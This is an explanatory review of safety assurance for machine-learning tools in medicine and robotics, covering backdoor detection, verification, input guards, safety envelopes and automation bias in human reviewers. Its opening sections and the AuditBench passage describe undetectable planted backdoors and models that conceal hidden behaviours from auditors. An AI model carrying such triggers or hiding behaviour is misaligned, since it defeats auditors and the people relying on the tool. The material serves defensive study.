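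Inspecting a model's internals is not always enough either. For certain simple models, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can detect it, even with access to the full model and the training data. Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can act only through the labels of training data, as in BadNets. The same training that teaches the model to recognise the trigger can teach a defender's model to recognise it. An auditor with full access and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted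 reconstruction. However, an auditor usually has no labelled trigger examples before the first incident.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, compares two ways of searching a finished model for backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast, but in large models the oddities become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing and arguably did best in the programme's competitions. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and say that the problem of completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved. They also found "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that an attacker can exploit like a planted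 trigger, so irrelevant cues are a security problem too.

Narrowing the domain does not protect against a planted fault, because an input with the trigger can still meet every limit. An X-ray of the right wrist from an approved machine is still within the domain after someone has changed 32 of its bits. Restricted deployment helps only if the operator controls the inputs. If the images travel over a closed network, an attacker has to break into the network or put a trigger in front of the machine. The operator has less control in a cobot cell where parts arrive from outside, because a trigger could be a sticker on a box.

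Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted developer has to assume a backdoor is possible. They discuss a remedy in which the customer supplies the random numbers and the developer proves that the training followed the agreed procedure. This takes considerably more computing than ordinary training, and it works only if the customer can specify the procedure. A hospital that buys a finished tool usually can't, so it depends on knowing who trained the model and what data they used.

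### Proofs and coverage

An auditor with full access can sometimes prove a property of a network for every input in a range. A common one is local robustness. For an image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it requires that

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

so that no combination of small changes to the pixels can change the label. A proof with a suitable $\varepsilon$ would have ruled out the altered school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich.

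Other proofs show that a system follows a rule across a whole range of situations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each of the system's networks had five inputs and 300 neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

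Network size is the main obstacle to proofs. In this type of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for tiny changes to individual pictures. A narrow domain makes proofs easier because, with a smaller range of inputs, more neurons are known from the start to be always on or always off.

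These proofs don't address the faults described above very well. Nobody can write "shows a broken wrist" as a formula, so a proof of local robustness establishes only that nearby images get the same label, which may be wrong. All ten retinal models could be proved locally robust, and adding a chest drain changes far too many pixels for such a proof to cover. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in theory, a developer could build a classifier that no efficient method can distinguish from a robust one, even though a slight change to any input can flip its answer.

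In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and wrote that no certification method existed for machine-learning software. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition still called verification an open problem. Proofs are most useful for small networks with few inputs, where engineers can state the required behaviour as a formula.

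Coverage measures show how much of a system its tests have exercised. For the most critical aviation software, engineers have to show that their tests exercise every condition that contributes to a decision. A neural network's code has hardly any such conditions, because every input runs through the same lines, so some researchers measure the share of neurons that at least one test activates. This share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because a neuron that responds to chest drains counts as covered after one image with a drain, whether or not the detector should be relying on drains. Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), found that test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects.

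### Searching inside imaging models

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes, is more promising for finding irrelevant cues. The 2019 study of the collapsed-lung detector made an early attempt, using software to group the positive test images by the network's internal activity and compare the groups' error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the pattern. The same method didn't produce useful groups for X-rays of limbs.

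Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated more of the search. They trained a collapsed-lung classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A test set with the same pairing couldn't have exposed reliance on the drain, because the drain would always indicate the right answer. The researchers used a balanced test set, with 25 patients for each combination of disease and drain. The classifier's accuracy in its worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

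Fel and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They took the 120 features that best distinguished patients with and without a collapsed lung, and asked a language model to describe each one and score how irrelevant it was to the diagnosis. This picked out drains, electrode leads, text printed on the image and image borders, without using any labels for drains. When they trained the classifier not to depend on these features, its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases. The figures are rough, with 25 patients in a group, and 56% is barely better than chance. The list of cues is probably more useful, because testers can collect cases for each cue.

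Access to a model's internals is less reliable for showing that the model does not use a piece of information. Casper and colleagues suggest that if a classifier can't read a user's politics from a language model's internal activity, this is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to those politics than any set of sample conversations. But Fel and colleagues also tried to remove information about the background from a network that recognises birds. At the layer where they removed it, a simple detector could barely find the background (AUC 0.59), but a more flexible detector still found it (AUC above 0.98), and it was easy to detect again in later layers. An auditor with only the simple detector would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

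Such studies also depend on good labels. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 simple detectors to successive stages of a medical image model. They found patterns consistent with reliance on drains, although the AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). They also looked at five images automatically labelled "no drain" and found a drain in three, so they advise caution about their own results.

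Recent evidence is mixed on whether inside access helps auditors of language models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigating these models did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts, though tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped. This result weakens the claim that auditors need inside access to find hidden behaviour, but *AuditBench* doesn't test the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which no practical number of prompts would reveal.

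Most outside auditors can't choose how much access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of the leading AI companies still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Because companies worry that auditors will leak their models, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the company's own servers or in a secure room on its premises. A supplier of a narrow medical or industrial tool could offer the same arrangements.

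### Explanations and validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations of single predictions. A common explanation is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung can't tell from it what the model detected there or whether it interpreted it correctly. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation on patients from the developers' own site and elsewhere as a more direct way to establish a tool's safety, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

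Later work supports the criticism of heat maps. *Mask of Truth* notes that in photographs of the eye, a model could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature. The heat map would then falsely reassure a doctor who checked the highlighted area.

But the argument concerns explanations for individual patients, and it doesn't rule out developers looking inside a model before anyone uses it. Fel and colleagues' list of cues identified groups that a validation study should include, without requiring a doctor to trust any prediction. These groups included patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and patients with a drain whose lung has recovered. Validation can measure the failure rate in such groups only if someone has thought to collect data on them.

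## Guards that keep the system within its limits

A policy guard is a rule outside the model, in software, hardware or procedure, that blocks, limits or redirects an input, output or action. Test results hold only for the operating domain, so guards are needed to keep other cases away from the model or prevent them from causing harm. Some guards check inputs before they reach the model. Others limit what the system can do with the model's outputs, or restrict who may use the system, on whom and with whose approval. Most systems need a combination, because each type of guard addresses only some failures. For example, an input check won't catch a wrong answer on an X-ray within the operating domain, and a speed limit won't help a patient whose fracture the system misses.

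### Checking the inputs

The simplest checks need no machine learning. Software can reject an X-ray examination if a view is missing, or if an image comes from an unlisted machine or is too dark to read. Eye-screening tools similarly reject poor photographs. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) puts an input guard in front of a model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship during refuelling. The guard continuously checks the format, range and integrity of the sensor readings.

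*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) expresses a self-parking car's whole operating domain as numerical ranges, such as rain in centimetres per hour and fog as visibility in metres. A probability model combines the current readings into a confidence score for the car's object detector.

They also used simulated drives to learn more exact limits. An expert should review such limits because they can be wrong. For a fast car in heavy rain, one learned rule allows operation when visibility is below about 2,600 metres but forbids it when visibility is better. This is backwards, probably because of which drives happened to be in the simulation.

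Checks like these catch only the departures that someone has listed. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, or "out-of-distribution" inputs, are an attempt to catch the rest. In one common design, engineers take the list of numbers $z$ by which the network summarises each image internally. They calculate the average $\mu$ of these lists over many valid images, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new image from the average is then

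$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

and the detector rejects the image if this distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that the detector rejects, say, 3% of valid images.

Testers can measure that 3% precisely, because they have plenty of valid images. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses is much harder to measure. If the detector catches all 29 randomly chosen inputs of one unfamiliar kind, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 10% of that kind. But nobody has a random sample of everything outside the domain, which is why Kläs and colleagues hesitated to include such detectors in their bound.

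ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that also appeared as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that simple boundaries are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when an input has many dimensions, as an image does. It adds that the network's own confidence is a risky guide because classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. Engineers can also monitor the output, for instance by training a simpler second network to predict whether the first one is right. This can catch mistakes on familiar inputs too.

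In the tests by Lei and colleagues, the share of off-topic questions that got through ranged from 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75% for a small Llama model. The researchers chose the questions, so a detector could do worse on inputs that nobody anticipated.

### What gets past an input check

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 cases that reach a system lie outside its domain. If the guard stops 18 of them and the model fails on half of the rest, that makes one failure. If the model fails on one in 1,000 cases inside the domain, the other 980 cases add 0.98 failures, for a total of 1.98.

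In general, the share of all cases that end in failure is

$$F = (1-q)\,f + q\,m\,h$$

where $q$ is the share of cases outside the domain, $m$ is the share of these that the guard misses, $h$ is the model's failure rate on the missed cases and $f$ is its failure rate inside the domain.

Without the guard there would be 10.98 failures per 1,000 cases, so the guard prevents more than four fifths of them. But the total is still about twice the rate the testers measured, and running more tests inside the domain wouldn't reveal the difference. If the guard had the small Llama model's 75% miss rate, the total would be about 8.5 per 1,000, and with Gemini's 0.1% it would be 0.99.

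The guard also makes mistakes in the other direction. If it rejects 3% of valid cases, another 29.4 cases per 1,000 go to a person or stop the machine. Together with the 18 that it rightly stops, that is about 4.7% of all cases. More than 60% of the rejected cases were fine. (The false rejections also lower the failure total slightly, to about 1.95 per 1,000, if they are unrelated to the model's mistakes.)

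A narrower domain needs a better guard. Suppose the engineers exclude more conditions, so that 10% of cases lie outside the domain. With the same guard, failures rise to 5.9 per 1,000. To bring the total back to 1.9, the guard would have to miss only about 2% of outside cases. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because the newly excluded cases may be easier for the model than truly strange ones. Still, a developer who narrows a domain to get a better test result may not have reduced the overall risk, because more of it then depends on the guard.

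The least certain number in the example is the model's 50% failure rate on missed cases. This rate applies only to outside cases that got past the guard, so measuring it on outside cases in general could mislead testers. If the detector relies on the model's confidence, it will tend to miss the inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, and the failure rate on missed cases could be close to 100%. The total would then be 2.98 per 1,000.

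### Limiting the actions

A limit on actions can prevent harm whether or not the model is right. For example, a cap on a robot arm's force still holds when its vision system mistakes a hand for a part. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated limits on force, pressure and speed from an earlier specification, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). Fraunhofer's *Cognitive robotics and new safety technologies for human robot collaboration* reports that nobody can yet show that AI-generated robot movements are safe under the standards, so Fraunhofer's researchers use a separate system to monitor the workspace.

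Limits on position have to allow for stopping distance. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and can decelerate at 5 m/s² needs 10 centimetres to stop. If the guard takes a tenth of a second to react, the arm travels another 10 centimetres before it starts to slow down. If the guard is triggered only when the arm reaches the boundary, the arm therefore stops 20 centimetres past it. TR 5469 accordingly calls for detection early enough that the system can still reach a safe state.

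A more elaborate guard can check each planned movement. In *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulated test environment for robots that work with people, the learned controller chooses an action about every 200 milliseconds. A "shield" calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach during the planned movement. If the movement fails the check, the robot follows the last movement that passed. The shield runs more often than the learned controller because a single check for the whole 200 milliseconds would have to allow for everything the person might do in that time, and the robot would hardly move.

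Limits that are too simple can make the learned component pointless. TR 5469 warns that the system may end up behaving like the limiter itself. For instance, a cobot always limited to the speed that is safe with a person right beside it will work at that speed even when the cell is empty.

### Limits that people can adjust

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) starts from a conflict between human oversight and speed. Machine learning can fail in ways that call for a person's judgement, but organisations use it partly because it is faster than people, and most of that advantage disappears if a person has to approve every decision. A safety envelope, a set of limits within which the system can act freely, avoids this delay.

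Sometimes engineers can prove that an envelope is safe. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. A car must stay far enough behind the one in front that it can stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as is physically feasible. A simplified version of the required distance is

$$d \ge v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ its reaction time and $b$ its braking power, while $v_f$ and $b_f$ are the speed and maximum braking power of the car in front. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second and the braking powers are 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 18.3 metres. Cars that all follow the full rules provably never collide with one another, however each one decides where to drive. But such a proof is possible only when people fully understand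 how the system and its surroundings move.

A circuit breaker doesn't require such understanding. Financial markets, for example, limit how far a price may move. This may prevent a catastrophe, but it guarantees much less, because much can go wrong before the price reaches the limit.

Manheim proposes a dynamic safety envelope as a compromise. Software monitors the situation, and people adjust the limits at a human pace when circumstances change. One example is a program that bans accounts for spreading propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker could craft messages that teach it to ban innocent users. If a separate detector detects a sudden change in the messages, the program can stop, or exclude the new data from its training, until someone has reviewed that data. Similarly, a safety engineer in a factory could halve a cobot's permitted speed for the first week after a new part arrives.

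Manheim knew of no system of this kind in 2018 and called the idea essentially a stopgap. It protects only against changes that the software or the people notice. One advantage is that the operator doesn't have to control the envelope, so a regulator or an industry body could set it.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose letting the system assess the current risk itself instead of always assuming the worst case. This could recover much of the speed lost to fixed limits. However, they acknowledge that the assessment often needs AI-based perception, so the guard would again depend on a learned component.

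### Rules for the people around the system

Procedural rules cover conditions that software can't measure. The invented wrist tool has several, including the training course for doctors, the tick box for casts and the radiologist's signature. Procedural rules are usually the weakest guards because they depend on busy people remembering them. Developers can strengthen many of them with software or hardware. For example, a login can block untrained users, and a key switch can stop operators from raising a robot's speed limit.

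The procedure also has to cover what happens after a rejection. If the wrist tool rejects an X-ray and nobody is assigned to read it promptly, the guard keeps a possible error out of the tool's failure statistics without protecting the patient.

### How much the model has to be trusted

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would base the safety argument on the guard. Conventional safety engineering requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. They would therefore keep the learned component from being critical by surrounding it with simpler guards, which provide the assurance with "few or no assumptions on the AI and ML components".

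The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the boundary, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to cross it. This safety argument holds however badly the learned pilot flies. Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing how a system is used, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. This is another reason to narrow the environment, besides the statistical ones.

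Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which gives the model itself some credit for how developers have trained, analysed, tested or restricted it. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is closer to this second perspective because it mostly concerns evidence for the learned component. The two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and Bloomfield and Rushby think both have merit.

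The main difficulty for guards is perception. A self-driving car's guard can check each planned manoeuvre against a model of the surroundings, but the car usually builds that model with machine learning. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits them. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before the impact, its perception system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else and unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A guard using the same information could not have checked the car's manoeuvres against her path.

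Engineers can give the guard a simpler way to detect hazards, such as a conventional collision detector connected to the brakes. However, its responses are crude. The main system may correctly recognise an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. The guard also doesn't cover other hazards, such as obstructing emergency responders. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of such incidents involving robotaxis in San Francisco.

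Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear power plants do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steers it back when it approaches the edge of a safe envelope, and a highly assured shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system doesn't need the strongest assurance because it mainly serves to make shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for learned systems, and the four that they consider assured all include a conventionally engineered backup guard. The most elaborate has several backup guards, each for a different kind of situation (a "micro-ODD"). For a car, one guard might combine radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, while another might look further ahead on highways and reduce the speed.

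Schneider and colleagues similarly write that safety concepts typically have to take responsibility away from the learned component. A conventional controller can do this for a cobot by limiting its speed and force, but no conventional program can tell whether an X-ray tool has missed a fracture. Guards for the X-ray tool can check only the image and the procedure, so safety inside the domain depends on the test results and the radiologist. Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically valid testing could contribute adequate assurance for systems with specific functions, among which they include decision support for medical images, since the required confidence may be modest.

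### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on how much the AI affects the safety function, the part of the system that has to prevent harm. The six levels range from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions within the safety function, to D, where it is not part of that function and cannot affect it. The technology class depends on whether developers can satisfy existing safety standards. They can do so for class I, and for class II with additional methods. According to the report, no adequate methods were known for class III when it was published in 2024. Deep learning models mostly fall into class II or III.

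At level D, existing standards are sufficient whatever the class, which gives developers a strong reason to keep the model out of the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues did this with their hydrogen model. The model only warns operators early, while a conventional controller shuts down refuelling when hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the concentration at which it can burn. A fault in the model's input guard or monitor may cause unnecessary action, but it can't disable the shutdown. But the model and the controller use the same sensor readings, so both would miss a leak that reaches no sensor.

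When the model does have a safety role, TR 5469 suggests three architectural measures and says that one may be sufficient:

- A detector looks for unsafe conditions and switches to a simpler backup without AI, which may just turn off the power.
- A supervisor restricts the model to a safe set of actions.
- Several models do the same job, and the system combines or votes on their outputs.

Voting seems the least convincing of these guards for learned components, since networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. The report recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to reduce this overlap.

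TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. In its *Artificial intelligence* project, DIN, the German standards body, lists the same scope for the requirements and the guidance, covering AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development in October 2026, so developers have no finished standard to certify against.

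### The AI Safety Envelope

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a test of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in different ways. The arm had learned its movements by trial and error, which gives no guarantee that they are safe. The researchers assessed how each risk on a list of general AI risks could affect the arm and chose a countermeasure for those that mattered. They then combined the measures into a layer around the learned controller, called the AI Safety Envelope.

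In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure by itself made the arm finish safely more often. Using all of them together improved safety more than any single one, which suggests that they catch different problems. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished safely without help, so the arm completed fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

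The project summary gives no percentages for either effect, so a factory manager can't tell whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, from the same two organisations, also report that their measures were effective in simulation, but they are probably describing the same project, so their report adds little independent support. The simulations also cover only the worker movements that the researchers thought of.

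### What guards cost

How much disruption false rejections cause depends on the setting. Suppose a cobot cell handles 1,000 parts per shift and has the guard from the earlier example, which rejects 4.7% of cases. If someone needs two minutes to clear each stop, the cell loses about 95 minutes, or a fifth of an eight-hour shift. At the same rate, a wrist tool that receives 1,900 examinations a year would pass about 90 of them to a doctor, fewer than two a week. The factory would probably have to fix its lighting or part fixtures before the guard became practical.

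Frequent false alarms also encourage staff to get around the guard. In the example, more than 60% of rejected cases are valid, so a nurse or machine operator will soon learn that most rejections are wrong. Suppose staff get a fifth of all rejected cases accepted anyway, perhaps by cropping an image or choosing a different machine from a menu. Another 3.6 outside cases per 1,000 then reach the model, which fails on half of them, so total failures rise from 1.95 to about 3.8 per 1,000. A stricter threshold could therefore make the system less safe if the extra false alarms lead enough staff to bypass the guard. Developers can look for such workarounds by logging resubmitted cases.

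Guards also take work to build and certify. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that both the checks and the responses add complexity and may introduce new failures. But engineers can often certify a simple guard by conventional methods even when they can't certify the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for cars, built from formal specifications, that keeps the model's output within set limits. The safety case under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 can then rely on the monitor even if the model fails without warning. This works only for requirements that engineers can specify formally, such as a speed limit.

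The most serious weakness is a blind spot that the guard shares with the model. The two may then fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, like the program versions that Knight and Leveson compared. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no one can feasibly confirm that failures are independent, and that some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, for example, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged the person for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a case.

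Engineers can reduce this risk by basing the guard on information that the model doesn't use. A light curtain stops a robot when someone interrupts a beam, so it works even if the person's clothes blend into the background of the model's camera image.

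## What human oversight adds and costs

Developers usually rely on a person to catch failures that guards can't detect, such as a fracture that an X-ray tool has missed. The person may have to approve every output before it takes effect (a "human in the loop"), as when a radiologist must sign each report that a tool drafts. Someone can instead watch the system work and stop it when something looks wrong, like an operator who stands by a robot with an emergency button. In other cases, a reviewer sees only the cases that the model or a guard flags.

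Requiring a person to approve each output slows the system to the reviewer's speed. Having someone monitor the system avoids this delay, but occupies them all day for very few interventions. Reviewing only flagged cases takes the least effort, but the reviewer never sees failures that weren't flagged.

### The arithmetic of a second reader

Take 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a disease. A model misses 10 of the 100, and a reader working alone misses 20%. If a patient gets a follow-up whenever either of them flags the scan, and their errors are independent, the reader finds eight of the model's ten misses and two patients slip through. But the reader may defer to the model on half the scans, accepting its answer without really checking. Five of the ten misses then get no proper look, the reader overlooks one of the other five, and six patients slip through. In general, the number of missed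 patients is

$$m\,\bigl(d + (1-d)\,r\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the number of patients the model misses, $d$ is the share of scans on which the reader defers and $r$ is the reader's own miss rate.

At 30 seconds a scan, the review takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. At $200 an hour it costs about $16,700. That is $2,100 for each additional patient found if the reader never defers, and $4,200 if the reader defers half the time.

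The result also depends on who makes the final decision. Letting either the reader or the model flag a scan combines their false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy scans, 965 healthy people get a follow-up instead of 495. A hospital may therefore let the reader make the final decision, but a reader who can dismiss the model's alarms will dismiss some correct ones. The table compares the arrangements.

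| Arrangement | Patients missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 20 | 83 hours |
| Model alone | 10 | None |
| Either can flag, reader never defers | 2 | 83 hours |
| Either can flag, reader defers half the time | 6 | 83 hours |
| Reader has the final say, defers half the time | 15 | 83 hours |
| Reader checks only the model's alarms and can dismiss them | 28 | 5 hours |

A human reader who has the final say and never defers to the model would miss 20 patients. Deferring helps because this model performs better than the reader. If the reader checks only the model's alarms, false alarms fall from 495 to about 25, but the reader can't catch any patients the model missed.

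A person with the final say can waste a model's advantage in practice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little, but the researchers suggest that some dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

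### How often readers defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested grade was right for the first ten, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

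These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. As Sánchez points out, a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use. Also, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The numbers compare good advice with bad advice, so the gap includes the help radiologists got from the good advice.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read them again with marks from a commercial software product on the images. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. In the formula above, this drop corresponds to deferring on about 45% of the scans, close to the half assumed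 in the example.

False alarms did not make the readers less accurate. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. The low unaided figure suggests that people and software find some of the same images difficult, so their errors are probably not independent. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers recommend that developers focus on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss a false alarm. But they don't want the software to mark more spots, since cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

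This was a pilot study, and nearly half of its cases were ones the software had got wrong. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study tested only one company's software and that the readers had little practice working with AI. More practice could make them either more sceptical or more trusting.

Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

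AI advice can still improve accuracy on average. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) reports that radiography staff and students became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice improves average accuracy if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. But a safety case relies on the reviewer to catch the model's errors, and those are the cases where the advice made participants less accurate.

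Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. In another experiment, doctors given wrong advice did about equally badly whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human expert. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that agreeing with an AI can also feel less risky, because someone who overrules it may later have to defend the decision.

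A more promising remedy is to make readers record their own answer before they see the model's. They can't defer to an answer they haven't seen, so $d$ should be close to zero if either party can flag a case. But the hospital then pays for a complete reading of every scan, and the model no longer helps readers by pointing out suspicious spots as they read.

### Rare failures and fast machines

In the example, the model clears 9,415 scans, ten of which show disease. A reader who checks the cleared scans encounters a miss about once in 940 scans, or once in nearly eight hours of reading. If the model improves until it misses one patient instead of ten, the reader encounters a miss once in about two working weeks. Better models therefore make the reader's job harder, because nearly every check confirms that the model was right.

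People also overlook things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. The paper suggests that AI could help by marking every abnormality, which might work if the software doesn't miss the same things the radiologists do.

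Reviewing individual cases won't reveal a high failure rate. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a model performs across a population.

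An operator watching a moving machine also has too little time to react. The robot arm from the earlier example moves at 1 m/s and needs 10 centimetres to brake. If the operator takes one second to notice a problem and press the button, the arm travels 1.1 metres before it stops, and a worker in a shared workspace may well be standing closer than that. The automatic guard stops the arm in 20 centimetres. Watching is also discouraging because dangerous failures are rare. If the arm has one every 100,000 hours, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will see one in 50 years on average.

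Manheim reaches a similar conclusion about fast systems in general. For a while, the strongest chess players were teams of people and computers, but they can't work together this way when decisions have to be made in real time. A person in a factory cell is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a worn gripper or a batch of unfamiliar parts, while an automatic guard handles the emergency stop.

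### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

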